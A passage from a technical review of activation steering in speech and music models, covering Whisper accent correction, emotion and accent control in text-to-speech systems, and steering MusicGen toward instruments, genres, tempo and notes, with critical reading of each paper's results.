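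Steering lowered the word error rate for all eight accents, from 37.3% to 3.5% for Canadian speakers and from 18.1% to 10.1% for Arabic speakers. It did better than lightweight fine-tuning on the five accents with fewer than 200 training pairs, but worse on the three with about 800. The researchers chose the test recordings so that the unsteered model made mistakes on half of them, so these error rates are not typical of everyday use. They also tried 32 layers and four steering strengths on the same recordings and don't describe a separate set for choosing the best combination, so the gains are probably overstated.

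The best layer to steer differed between the two studies. Accent correction worked best in layers 15 to 19 and made transcription much worse in the last layer, but SAE steering suppressed the most hallucinations in large-v3 when applied to the last layer. Sun and colleagues suggest that a change in the last layer leaves no later encoder layers to adapt to it. That matters for accented speech, because the decoder still needs accurate information about every word, but much less for noise, which has no words to preserve. Testing Aparin and colleagues' method in the middle layers with a text-based measure would show whether the last layer is best for stopping invented text or only for changing the filter's decision.

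## Steering emotion and accent in text-to-speech models

While the Whisper experiments used steering to correct errors, text-to-speech researchers have mostly used it to change how a synthetic voice sounds. Vectors built much like those in contrastive activation addition (CAA) can make a voice sound angrier or sadder, or weaken its foreign accent. At moderate strength, the words usually stay intelligible. Steering conveys emotion about as well as a written instruction does, and somewhat better when the words being spoken suggest a different emotion from the intended one. Much of this evidence comes from automatic emotion scores, which do not always match listeners' judgments.

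### How EmoSteer-TTS builds a vector

Many current systems clone voices. Given a text and a short reference recording, they speak the text in the recording's voice and usually its mood. In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered three such systems, F5-TTS, E2-TTS and CosyVoice2, which all use flow matching to turn noise into a spectrogram. The researchers built vectors for six emotions from 6,900 recordings in English and Chinese.

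1. The model synthesises speech from emotional and from neutral reference recordings. The researchers stretch or shrink each sequence of activations to the same number of frames, and at each frame i of a chosen layer they compute CAA's difference of means between emotional and neutral speech, which gives a separate vector uᵢ for every frame. They then scale the result to unit length.
2. To find the frames that carry the emotion, they take one uᵢ at a time and add it at every position while the model synthesises neutral speech. An emotion recogniser called emotion2vec estimates the probability Pᵢ that the result expresses the target emotion.
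3. They keep the 200 frames with the highest Pᵢ and combine them into one vector, ŝ = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are the softmax of the Pᵢ.
4. While the model runs, they add this vector, with strength α, to the activation x and restore its original length:

x̂ = (x + αŝ) · ‖x‖ / ‖x + αŝ‖.

Because every Pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, so ŝ is close to a plain average of the selected frames. It also no longer varies over time. The code in the paper adds ŝ only to the frames of the reference recording, not to those the model generates. In effect, the model imitates a more emotional version of the reference.

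The same vector can remove an emotion. The researchers replace x with x − β(ŝ · x)ŝ and again restore the length. With a vector of unit length, β = 1 removes the emotional component exactly. They use β = 2.5, which reverses the component and makes it 1.5 times as large, so what they call erasure is closer to steering in the opposite direction.

In F5-TTS, steering five layers spread through the network worked better than steering a block of neighbouring layers. Steering during all 32 refinement steps had the largest effect, while steering during only the first third had little effect.

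### Results and the emotion classifier

The table gives results at strength α = 2. WER comes from Whisper's transcripts of the synthetic speech. Speaker similarity compares the output with the voice in the reference recording. Emotion similarity compares it with real emotional speech, measured first with the emotion2vec model and then with SenseVoice.

| System | WER | Speaker similarity | Emotion similarity |
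|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, unsteered | 2.14% | 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| F5-TTS, steered | 2.79% | 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| E2-TTS, unsteered | 2.71% | 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| E2-TTS, steered | 3.28% | 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| CosyVoice2, prompted | 2.71% | 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| CosyVoice2, steered | 2.83% | 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.29 |

Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on emotion and slightly lower on speaker similarity. The prompted model's figures come from the paper's appendix, where all systems received the same test inputs. The main comparison scored rival systems on their developers' demonstration clips, which use other sentences and voices. Listeners rated the naturalness of steered CosyVoice2 at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for EmoVoice, the best prompted system. Listeners were never asked which emotion they heard. At a steering strength of about 3, the speech could become unintelligible.

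Xie and colleagues used the same classifier, emotion2vec, to filter the recordings, select the frames and score the output. They discarded recordings whose emotion the classifier did not recognise with at least 60% confidence. A vector could therefore score well by matching the classifier's quirks. The agreement with SenseVoice makes this less likely, but both models might respond to the same superficial cues, such as raised pitch.

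Such automatic scores can barely change even when listeners hear a large difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) steered another system, IndexTTS2, with a mean-difference vector, with six selected SAE features, and with six random ones. For anger, emotion2vec similarity was 0.910 with the vector, 0.912 with the selected features and 0.892 with the random ones. Twenty listeners rated how well the speech expressed the intended emotions on a scale from 0 to 5, and their average ratings, in the same order, were 3.10, 3.22 and 1.82. These ratings also confirm that listeners can hear the intended emotion when speech is steered with an ordinary mean-difference vector, and that using SAE features instead improves the result only slightly.

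### Two-stage speech synthesis

CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2 produce speech in two stages. A language model first writes a sequence of speech tokens, then a flow-matching model renders them as a spectrogram, which a vocoder converts into sound:

tokens = LM(text, reference), spectrogram = Flow(tokens, reference).

EmoSteer-TTS acts on the second stage. F5-TTS and E2-TTS have no separate language model, so for them there is no choice to make.

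In *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model or the flow-matching model in CosyVoice2 is responsible for emotional expression. For 300 sentences, they gave one model an emotional reference and the other a neutral one, then measured how closely the pitch and loudness curves agreed between emotions, where 1 means identical. When only the language model received the emotional reference, average agreement was 0.308 for loudness and 0.109 for pitch. When only the flow-matching model received it, agreement was 0.737 for loudness and 0.305 for pitch. Lower agreement means larger differences between emotions, so the language model determines most of the melody and emphasis. The test did not measure harshness, breathiness or other voice qualities, which the flow-matching model might control. Two neutral readings of the same sentence would also differ somewhat, and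 comparing them would show how much of the variation is due to emotion.

The researchers then built vectors from recordings in which, where possible, the same speaker says the same sentence neutrally and with emotion. They took activations at the last token, added the vector to the attention outputs of the language model, and rescaled the result to its original length, as Xie and colleagues did. To choose layers, they trained linear probes to recognise emotion and tried steering the layers where the probes did well. The correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across CosyVoice2's layers was only about 0.5. Steering the first layer of IndexTTS2 made speech much harder to understand.

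### Mixing emotions by adding vectors

If emotions are separate directions, adding them in proportion should give a mixture:

v(mix) = Σ pₑvₑ, with the proportions pₑ adding up to 1.

Wang, Tan and colleagues based the proportions on how raters had disagreed when labelling real recordings. If two of three raters heard happiness and one heard sadness, the happy vector got a weight of 2/3 and the sad vector 1/3. The table shows how well emotion2vec's ranking of the emotions in the output matched the raters' ranking. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is what chance would give. The vectors came partly from other recordings in CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, but not from any in IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations.

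| Method in CosyVoice2 | Rank correlation, CREMA-D | Speaker similarity, CREMA-D | Rank correlation, IEMOCAP | Speaker similarity, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.871 | – | 0.888 |
| Prompt naming the emotions | 0.111 | 0.853 | 0.126 | 0.874 |
| Prompt with percentages | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.082 | 0.876 |
| Language model, α = 5 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| Flow matching, α = 1.5 | 0.072 | 0.836 | 0.216 | 0.869 |
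| Flow matching, α = 2 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
| Both stages, α = 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 0.246 | 0.869 |

The clearest advantage of steering the language model is that it preserves the speaker's voice. Its advantage in mixing emotions is less certain. The rank correlations for flow-matching steering rise and fall irregularly with strength, so small differences between methods may be noise, and even the best correlation for language-model steering is low. With language-model steering, the dominant emotion gained the most in 72% of CREMA-D clips, but very weak flow-matching steering, which had a rank correlation of about zero, already reached 66%. Emotion vectors can therefore be added, but the resulting speech matches the intended proportions only roughly.

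Steering and prompting together raised the correlation on CREMA-D to 0.319 but made the speech sound less natural, a drawback the paper plays down. Listeners' naturalness ratings fell from 4.11 to 3.00 on CREMA-D and from 3.88 to 2.54 on IEMOCAP. Steering the language model alone changed the ratings much less, to 3.96 and 3.91. Only 10 to 13 people gave these ratings, and they did not rate the emotion. Steering both stages strongly (α = 2.5) raised WER on IEMOCAP from 6.7% to 20.9%.

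For single emotions, steering compares best with prompting when the words and the intended emotion conflict, such as "I'm fine" said in a frustrated voice. On the sentences with the greatest conflict, emotion2vec gave the target emotion an average probability of 0.197 without control, 0.436 with a prompt and 0.504 with steering at α = 6. On sentences with little conflict, the prompt did slightly better, at 0.649 against 0.638. On the conflicting sentences, the prompted speech was also easier to transcribe, with a WER of 4.0%, against 8.7% with steering and 9.2% without control. A strength of 6 is above the range the researchers call stable, which ends at 4.5. In IndexTTS2, which has a built-in emotion control, steering gained almost nothing on the conflicting sentences (0.681 against 0.667).

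### How the two stages represent emotion

Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, looked for the cause of these differences in CosyVoice2's activations. They trained emotion probes on some speakers, then tested them on new recordings of the same speakers and on other speakers. In the language model, the best accuracy was 80% for familiar speakers and 71% for new ones. In the flow-matching model, it was 89% and 62%. The flow-matching model contains plenty of information about emotion, but in a form that depends more on who is speaking. It also receives a speaker embedding, which the language model does not, so altering its activations can easily alter the voice.

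The second measurement was local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in near a given point. The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. The researchers computed this for each emotion separately and for all emotions pooled. In the language model, pooling raised the estimate by 0.84 on average, which suggests that each emotion adds directions of its own. In the flow-matching model, pooling lowered it by 1.48, which suggests that the emotions share much of the same space. Emotions should therefore be easier to combine in the language model, where their directions appear more separate.

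This explains the loss of speaker similarity well, but there is less evidence for the link to mixing. The study's steering results are not a second test, because they repeat those of *CoCoEmo* without the rows for α = 1.5, where flow matching performed as well as the language model on IEMOCAP. *DUET* (2026) also reports that emotion is nearly orthogonal to speaker identity in diffusion and flow-matching speech models, which seems to contradict the finding that the two are entangled. Both could be true if emotion directions are nearly orthogonal to speaker directions but vary from one speaker to the next.

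### Emotion vectors that nearly coincide

Adding vectors that point the same way cannot produce distinct mixtures. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports this problem in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built mean-difference vectors for four emotions and had the steered model read 720 neutral sentences.

| Vector | Probability of requested emotion | Same, for real speech | Probability of happiness | WER |
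|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.717 | 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.633 | 0.481 | 61.8% |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.448 | 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprised | 0.136 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 71.5% |

Only the sad vector fully produced its intended emotion, while the angry and surprised vectors made the speech sound happy. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the emotion scores and left the word error rate between 21% and 29%, compared with 24.3% without steering. The emotion vectors therefore have a specific effect, but often not the intended one.

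This result is predictable from the vectors. An anger vector computed from half of the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with an anger vector from the other half, and 0.60 with a surprise vector. The sadness vector was far from all the others. Yet at one of the steered layers, a probe could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The layer therefore contained information that distinguishes the three emotions, but a difference of means mostly captured what they have in common, perhaps their high energy.

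Kuli then removed part of the shared direction s from each vector, using v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v · s)s. Keeping half of the shared direction (β = 0.5) raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288 on a smaller set of sentences, halved the probability of happiness, and brought the word error rate down to the unsteered level. Removing all of it left the anger vector with almost no effect. Surprise did not improve at any setting. Part of the shortfall in anger comes from Moshi itself, because real angry recordings lost 60% of their anger score when the model re-rendered them.

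Kuli tested one compressed version of one model and did not use human listeners. But comparing vectors from separate groups of speakers takes little work and requires no synthesis, so researchers could do this check before mixing emotions in any system.

### Trained emotion vectors

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, trained the steering instead of computing it from averages. They added a layer to an earlier version of CosyVoice that changes each output activation h of the language model to

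h′ = h + α · 0.001 · hWₑ,

where Wₑ is a learned matrix for emotion e. The added vector depends on h, so it can differ at every token, unlike an extracted vector. The original weights stay frozen. Training used recordings of ten speakers, each reading the same sentences in five emotional states including neutral. Every version in the table also receives a written emotion prompt, so the first row shows what prompting achieves alone.

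| Version | Trained parameters | Emotion accuracy | WER | Speaker similarity | Listeners' emotion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 69.7% | 7.4% | 0.82 | 3.67 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 311 million | 69.7% | 8.8% | 0.92 | 3.79 |
| EmoShift, α = 1 | 10 million | 74.3% | 7.9% | 0.82 | 3.96 |
| EmoShift, α = 3 | 10 million | 75.9% | 11.6% | 0.82 | – |
| Fine-tuned with EmoShift | 321 million | 72.9% | 6.8% | 0.93 | – |

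Both a classifier and ten listeners found that EmoShift expressed emotion better than prompting or full fine-tuning did. The listeners gave similar naturalness ratings to EmoShift (4.14), the unmodified model (4.07) and the fully fine-tuned model (3.93). However, full fine-tuning reproduced the speakers' voices much better than EmoShift did.

Increasing the steering strength raised accuracy by less than two points and WER by almost four, and accuracy dropped sharply at α = 4. In a separate test, listeners judged the stronger of two neighbouring settings more surprised 68% of the time, but happier only 49% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their layer with an extracted vector in the same model, so it is unclear whether training is worth the extra effort.

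### Neutralising an accent

When a text-to-speech model clones a voice from a reference recording, it also copies the speaker's accent. Yang and Hansen (*Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, 2026) tried to remove a Mandarin accent from English speech while keeping the voice. They used Qwen3-TTS, whose language model writes the main speech token at each step and passes its activations to a smaller network that adds acoustic detail. They computed a vector v by subtracting the mean activation for American-accented references from the mean for Mandarin-accented ones. At every generated token, they subtracted αv from the activation in one layer, where α sets the steering strength, and then rescaled the activation vector to its original length.

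A speaker normally has only one accent, so a vector built from four accented and four American speakers could also encode their voices. To reduce this risk, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch and resonances of most reference recordings. Without these alterations, the vector removed slightly more of the accent but also slightly more of the speaker's voice. The table shows the effect of steering layer 15 with α = 1.

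| Model and speakers | Classified as American | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, same speakers | 0% → 97.3% | 4.0% → 2.6% | 0.85 → 0.73 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, same speakers | 1.1% → 88.7% | 3.4% → 2.2% | 0.84 → 0.76 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, new speakers | 0% → 48.9% | 56.4% → 32.4% | 0.78 → 0.74 |

Thirteen listeners also heard a clearly weaker accent, and rated the steered voice's similarity to the original above 4.1 out of 5. Yang and Hansen estimate that about a quarter of the fall in speaker similarity comes from the accent change itself. After they removed accent information from the speaker embeddings, a verification system accepted at least 95% of the larger model's steered clips as coming from the original speaker.

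The accent classifier was trained on the same collections used for the vector and the first test. On the new speakers, it labelled only 3% of the unsteered clips as Mandarin-accented, although all the speakers had Mandarin as their first language. The 48.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of their accent the steering removed.

Steering might also work by weakening the influence of the reference recording. If Qwen3-TTS tends toward clear American English when it follows the reference less closely, anything that weakens this influence would reduce the accent, lower WER and make the voice less similar, as in the table. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would test this, but Yang and Hansen don't report doing so. They also don't compare steering with fine-tuning. They couldn't compare it with an equivalent prompt because the systems they considered could not combine a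 cloned voice with an instruction about a second-language accent.

At α = 2, the voice changed much more, and steering early layers often kept the model from finishing. Even at α = 1, the share of new-speaker clips that finished properly fell from 97% to 92%.

### Changes from the language-model recipe

Steering speech also involves choosing when to steer. EmoSteer-TTS searches for the most emotional frames to build its vector, but it doesn't show that the search is necessary. Using more frames strengthened the emotion until about 200, so averaging may matter as much as selection, and a vector from 200 random frames would be a useful comparison. Timing clearly matters for intonation. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) reports experiments on CSM, a speech generator, using a vector for the pitch pattern that distinguishes questions from statements. The model often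 failed to stop speaking when the whole sentence was steered, but steering only the final word kept the length within about two frames of the original.

Most of these methods also control the size of the change. Kuli scales the vector to the typical activation length in each layer, and Xie, Wang, Yang and their co-workers restore the activation's original length after adding the vector. Restoring the length prevents unusually large activations but shrinks the original content. If the added vector αv is as long as the original activation x and at right angles to it, only 71% of x remains after rescaling. As α grows, the activation approaches pure emotion or accent, with no information about the words. Length control therefore cannot prevent unintelligible speech at high strength. EmoShift works without it, and none of the papers that restore the length reports a test without that step.

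In two-stage systems, the language model is usually the better place to steer, mainly because steering there preserves the speaker's voice. The procedure is also the closest to ordinary CAA, since it adds one constant vector at each generated token. It does not require a language model that was pretrained on text. Mean-difference vectors changed the emotion both in CosyVoice2, whose language model began as the text model Qwen2, and in IndexTTS2, whose language model did not start from a pretrained text model.

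## Steering MusicGen toward instruments, genres and notes

Researchers can check steered speech by counting the words that differ from the script, but music has no script, so they have to rely on classifiers, measures of audio quality and listeners. Most of the work on recorded music has used MusicGen, Meta's text-to-music model. Steering works best for single notes. At the highest steering strength tested, the requested note was the most prominent in about two thirds of clips, compared with just over a third when the researchers only named it in the prompt. Steering toward chords, scales and chord progressions had much less effect, although classifiers can identify all three from MusicGen's activations.

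### Four token streams and two runs

For each of the 50 time steps in a second of sound, MusicGen generates a rough EnCodec token from codebook 1 and three more tokens that add detail. It staggers the four token streams so that the rough token is generated before the finer ones. The table shows which time step of the sound each token belongs to.

| Model step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
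| Codebook 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Codebook 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Codebook 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Codebook 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

MusicGen predicts four tokens at each step, so half a minute of music takes about 1,500 steps instead of 6,000. It predicts all four from a single residual stream vector, so a steering vector affects all four token streams. EnCodec's tokens for a repeated sound can differ, but this is less of a problem for steering than for copying because steering doesn't need the tokens to match.

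MusicGen also runs twice at each step, once with the text prompt and once without. It combines the two sets of logits as

logits = u + γ(c − u),

where c comes from the run with the prompt, u from the run without it, and γ is usually 3. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. It also means that researchers have to choose which run to steer. Suppose a steering vector raises one token's logit by δ in any run that receives it. Steering both runs raises the final logit by δ, and steering only the run with the prompt raises it by 3δ. Steering only the run without the prompt lowers it by 2δ, the opposite of what the researcher wanted. Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, steered both runs because this consistently gave better and more stable music.

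### Adding an instrument

Early interpretability work on MusicGen looked for musical information inside the model. *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models* (2024) tested whether simple techniques developed for text models also work on MusicGen. *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe on every attention head. In the largest version of the model, the best head detected drums with 95% accuracy and bass with 92%. Only a few heads carried much information about the key.

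The same team used such probes for steering in *SMITIN*, adapting a method for making language models more truthful. To train the probes, they mixed recordings with and without a given instrument. They then changed each head's output z to

z + α · w · σ · θ,

where θ is the probe's weight vector, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along θ, and α is the overall strength. The weight w depends on the probe's accuracy:

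w = [ (accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) ]³.

A head whose accuracy is halfway between the lowest and the highest gets a weight of only 1/8, so the most accurate heads receive most of the steering.

Steering at every step often changed the music too abruptly, so SMITIN steers at every fifth step, or ten times per second. It uses the 16 most accurate probes to check whether the instrument is already there.

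1. Each of the 16 probes estimates the probability that the instrument is present, and the software takes the median.
2. If the median reaches a threshold, steering stops.
3. If the median is below the threshold while steering is on, the software multiplies the weights by 1 − Δ, where Δ is the change in the median since the last check. Steering thus weakens as the instrument emerges and strengthens if it fades.
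4. If the median falls below the threshold while steering is off, steering resumes with its original weights.

To test this, the researchers had MusicGen continue a three-second recording that lacked the instrument and, in a second task, generate music from a text prompt. They measured the share of time steps at which the 16 probes detected the instrument. They also measured Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which uses an audio model to turn clips into vectors and compares the generated clips, as a group, with real music. A lower FAD is better. The table averages the results for drums, bass, guitar and piano.

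| Method | Continuation: instrument detected | Continuation: FAD | Text prompt: instrument detected | Text prompt: FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.319 | 26.2% | 0.482 |
| Adding the instrument to the prompt | 12.8% | 0.350 | 30.8% | 0.479 |
| Steering at every step | 49.9% | 0.420 | 52.0% | 0.538 |
| SMITIN, α = 5 | 23.3% | 0.336 | 29.7% | 0.487 |
| SMITIN, α = 10 | – | – | 39.5% | 0.497 |

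SMITIN clearly did better than prompting at continuing a recording, perhaps because a prompt such as "add drums" is poorly suited to that task. When the model generated music from text, SMITIN did better only at the higher strength. Monitoring kept the FAD low but made steering much less effective. The drop was largest for piano, which the probes detected 85.2% of the time with steering at every step and 8.7% with SMITIN.

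The same probes steer the model and measure success, so steering could raise the score without producing an audible instrument. A listening test makes this less likely. Listeners heard the instrument 76% of the time in continuations with above-median probe scores, compared with 39% in the rest. However, the researchers did not report these answers by method, so the test doesn't show whether listeners heard the instrument more often with SMITIN than with a prompt. Listeners rated the quality of continuations similarly for all methods. For music generated from text, the average ratings were 3.80 out of 5 for SMITIN, 3.67 for no steering and 3.55 for steering at every step.

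Probes trained on ten pairs of clips, about a minute of music, raised the detection rate in continuations to 31.0%, compared with 23.3% for probes trained on the full data. The researchers suggest that the weaker probes are less confident, so steering stays on for longer. The ten-pair probes also raised the FAD slightly, to 0.357.

### Changing tempo and brightness

Facchiano and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, although their title uses the term "activation patching". They had a language model write 100 prompts for each of four kinds of music: fast, slow, bright and dark. They took the activations from the end-of-sequence token after each prompt. They chose the layer whose vector worked best and added that vector to every layer at every step. This worked better than giving each layer its own vector.

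The table shows the results on 50 new prompts, with the vector multiplied by 1.25. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by energy, and is higher for brighter sounds.

| Direction | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| Fast | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| Dark | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |
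| Bright | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |

These are large changes, and the researchers measured them in the sound itself rather than with a probe on the model. For brightness, vectors from as few as ten prompts had a clear effect. The FAD rose sharply once the multiplier exceeded about 1.5. These FAD values are not comparable with SMITIN's, and without a figure for unsteered music, we can't tell from them how much quality was lost.

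The slow-tempo prompts also ask for calm or restful music, and the fast-tempo prompts for lively or exhilarating music, so the vector may change the music's energy as well as its speed. Facchiano and colleagues did not test the simple alternative of adding "slow" or "fast" to the prompt. They argue that changing the prompt only draws a new sample, whereas steering allows gradual adjustment.

These vectors may also reflect what the text encoder learned about words such as "calm", because the researchers computed the vectors from prompts. SMITIN trained its probes on recordings without a text prompt, so those probes are better evidence of what MusicGen learned from music.

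### Mixing genres

In *Fine-Grained control over Music Generation with Activation Steering* (June 2025), Panda, Joe and colleagues tried to add elements of one genre to another. They considered two kinds of direction: the difference of means between recordings of two genres, and the weights of a linear probe trained to tell the genres apart.

The two directions can differ considerably. If both genres have the same pattern of variation, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

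Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations. A probe therefore gives less weight to directions in which music varies a lot within each genre, such as loudness, while a difference of means includes them in full.

Panda and colleagues report that probes trained with squared error worked better than probes trained with the usual classification loss, but give no figures for this or for the comparison with mean differences. The SMITIN paper did compare the two kinds of direction, and neither was clearly better. In continuations, mean differences raised the average detection rate from 23.3% to 27.8% and the FAD from 0.336 to 0.341. Most of the gain in detection came from bass, while the probe direction was better for drums.

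To steer, Panda and colleagues replaced each activation h with

(h + αr) / (1 + α),

where r is the steering direction, scaled to unit length. They say that the division preserves the activation's length, but this is true only if r is as long as h and points the same way. If h is much longer than r, the formula mostly shrinks h.

They scored the results with CLAP, a model trained on pairs of recordings and text descriptions. CLAP divided its probability between the original genre and the target:

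| Change | Part of the model steered | Target genre before | Target genre after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock to pop | Residual stream | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Folk to hip-hop | Residual stream | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Hip-hop to folk | Residual stream | 0.6% | 25.0% |
| Rock to folk | Attention output | 0.03% | 5.7% |
| Folk to rock | Attention output | 0.4% | 32.9% |

CLAP rated the original genre as more likely every time, which Panda and colleagues count as success because they wanted a mixture. But CLAP compared only two genres, so anything that made a rock track less typical of rock, including distortion from the steering, could have raised its score for pop. Steering with random vectors of the same magnitude would show how much of the change is specific to the target genre. Adding more genre labels would also help, since a real shift toward pop should raise the score for pop more than the score for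 jazz.

### Targeting notes and chords

In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) aimed for more exact control with MusicRFM. They used SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips labelled with music theory concepts, to find directions for properties such as the note C♯ or a minor chord.

1. They ran the clips through MusicGen and averaged the activations in each layer over time.
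2. For each layer, they trained a classifier f to recognise the property. Unlike a linear probe, f can learn curved boundaries.
3. For each clip i, they computed the gradient gᵢ, which shows how f's output changes when the activations change slightly, and combined the gradients into a matrix M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.
4. They stretched the activations along the directions in which M is largest and trained the classifier again, for 15 rounds in total.
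5. They kept the version that scored best on held-out clips and used the top eigenvector of M, called q, for steering. This is the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive on average.

During generation, each layer's activation h becomes

h + η · w · φ(t) · b(t) · q.

Here η sets the overall strength and w is the layer's weight. The schedule φ(t) lets the strength change over time, and b(t) switches steering on at a random 30% of steps.

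Zhao and colleagues set each layer's weight, w, to its rescaled probe score raised to a power, for which they chose 1.05. They call this weighting exponential, but with that power it is almost proportional to the score, and simple proportional weighting gave similar results.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, steering MusicGen at only some steps kept the music closer to its prompt than steering only some layers. Steering all 48 layers equally at every step produced the right note 96.4% of the time, according to a classifier, but lowered the CLAP score, which measures the similarity between the music and its prompt, from 0.332 for unsteered MusicGen to 0.155. Steering at a random 45% of steps kept accuracy at 88.4% with a CLAP score of 0.287. Steering only the best 12 layers gave nearly the same accuracy, 88.2%, but a lower CLAP score of 0.263. Zhao and colleagues did not test weaker steering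 at every step, which could give the same average steering strength, so it is unclear whether the random gaps themselves help.

The next table shows how often a classifier detected the requested property when MusicGen was steered toward it and when the prompt named it. Steering used the highest strength in the main experiment (η = 0.60).

| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
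|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8.3% | 43.6% | 82.4% | 95.2% |
| Interval | 8.3% | 10.4% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Chord type | 25.0% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Scale | 14.3% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Chord progression | 5.3% | 6.5% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Time signature | 12.5% | 13.9% | 24.5% | 26.7% |

The abstract reports that note accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.82, but the 0.23 was measured with the weakest steering, not without steering. Prompting is a better baseline, and strong steering still nearly doubles its accuracy. The CLAP score fell from 0.332 without steering to 0.303, slightly more than the abstract's "approximately 0.02".

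Combining the prompt with weak steering may be the most useful setting. At η = 0.15, this raised note accuracy to 65.7%, while the CLAP score and the distance from ordinary MusicGen output stayed nearly the same as with the prompt alone.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the notes without using MusicGen's activations. They measured the energy at each of the twelve pitches and counted a clip as correct if the requested note had the most. The success rate was 36.0% with the prompt, 66.5% with steering and 85.1% with both. A separate chord detector found the requested chord type in 26.4% of clips with the prompt and 35.0% with steering. These checks make it unlikely that steering changed the classifier's output without changing the music.

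For tempo, they counted note onsets instead of beats, because beat detectors missed audible differences between fast and slow clips. By their weighted measure, prompts for slow and fast music gave 25.0 and 30.6 onsets per second, while the strongest steering gave 18.7 and 31.7. Steering slowed the music much more than the slow prompt did, but made it only slightly faster than the fast prompt did. Steering also lowered the CLAP score to 0.280.

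Twelve listeners rated the steered clips higher, with average scores rising from 57.1 to 72.9 for notes and from 59.7 to 73.5 for chords. They gave a single score for quality and control together. They heard only two examples of each kind of control, and none that relied on a prompt alone. Scores rose about as much for chords as for notes, but the automatic checks found a much smaller effect on chords, so listeners may have responded to something other than the chord type.

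Steering two properties at once, such as a note and a chord, lowered the CLAP score much more than steering one. At η = 0.60, the requested note was present 92.0% of the time, but the CLAP score was only 0.133. Steering with directions learned from real music involved a similar trade-off. As the strength rose from 0.15 to 0.60, accuracy on the musical key rose from 14.8% to 61.9%, while the CLAP score fell from 0.315 to 0.247.

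### Changing the strength over time

Zhao and colleagues tested whether steering could gradually shift the music from one note to another. They lowered the steering strength for the first note from 0.45 to zero over 1,500 steps, or 30 seconds, while raising it for the second from zero to 0.45. Across 500 pairs of notes, the classifier's average probability for the first note fell as its average probability for the second rose. Single-note schedules that rose, decayed or followed a sine wave also worked as intended.

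These clips matched their prompts less well than those in the main experiment, with a CLAP score of 0.250 for the crossfades. This is probably because the schedule formula leaves out b(t), so steering acted at every step. Exponential decay scored much better, at 0.312. But it also applies less steering overall, averaging about a third of full strength over 30 seconds, compared with half for linear decay, so the shape of the curve may not explain the better score.

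SMITIN adjusts the steering strength in response to the music instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) used a more formal kind of feedback to steer the Multitrack Music Transformer, Dong and colleagues' model of written music, with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The SAE keeps only the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so weak steering has no effect and gradual changes are impossible. For example, if the weakest feature it keeps has a strength of 2, raising the target feature from 0 to 1.5 does nothing.

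Prokopiou and colleagues set the strength with a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering:

λ(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂ Σe(s) + K₃[e(t) − e(t − 1)],

where e(t) is the remaining gap between the target and the current value, the sum runs over all steps so far, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants. As long as the gap remains, the sum keeps growing, until the target feature is strong enough for the SAE to keep. This allowed smooth changes in pitch and note duration with less steering. It also brought the output 5% closer to the reference music than constant steering did, by a distance measure similar to FAD.

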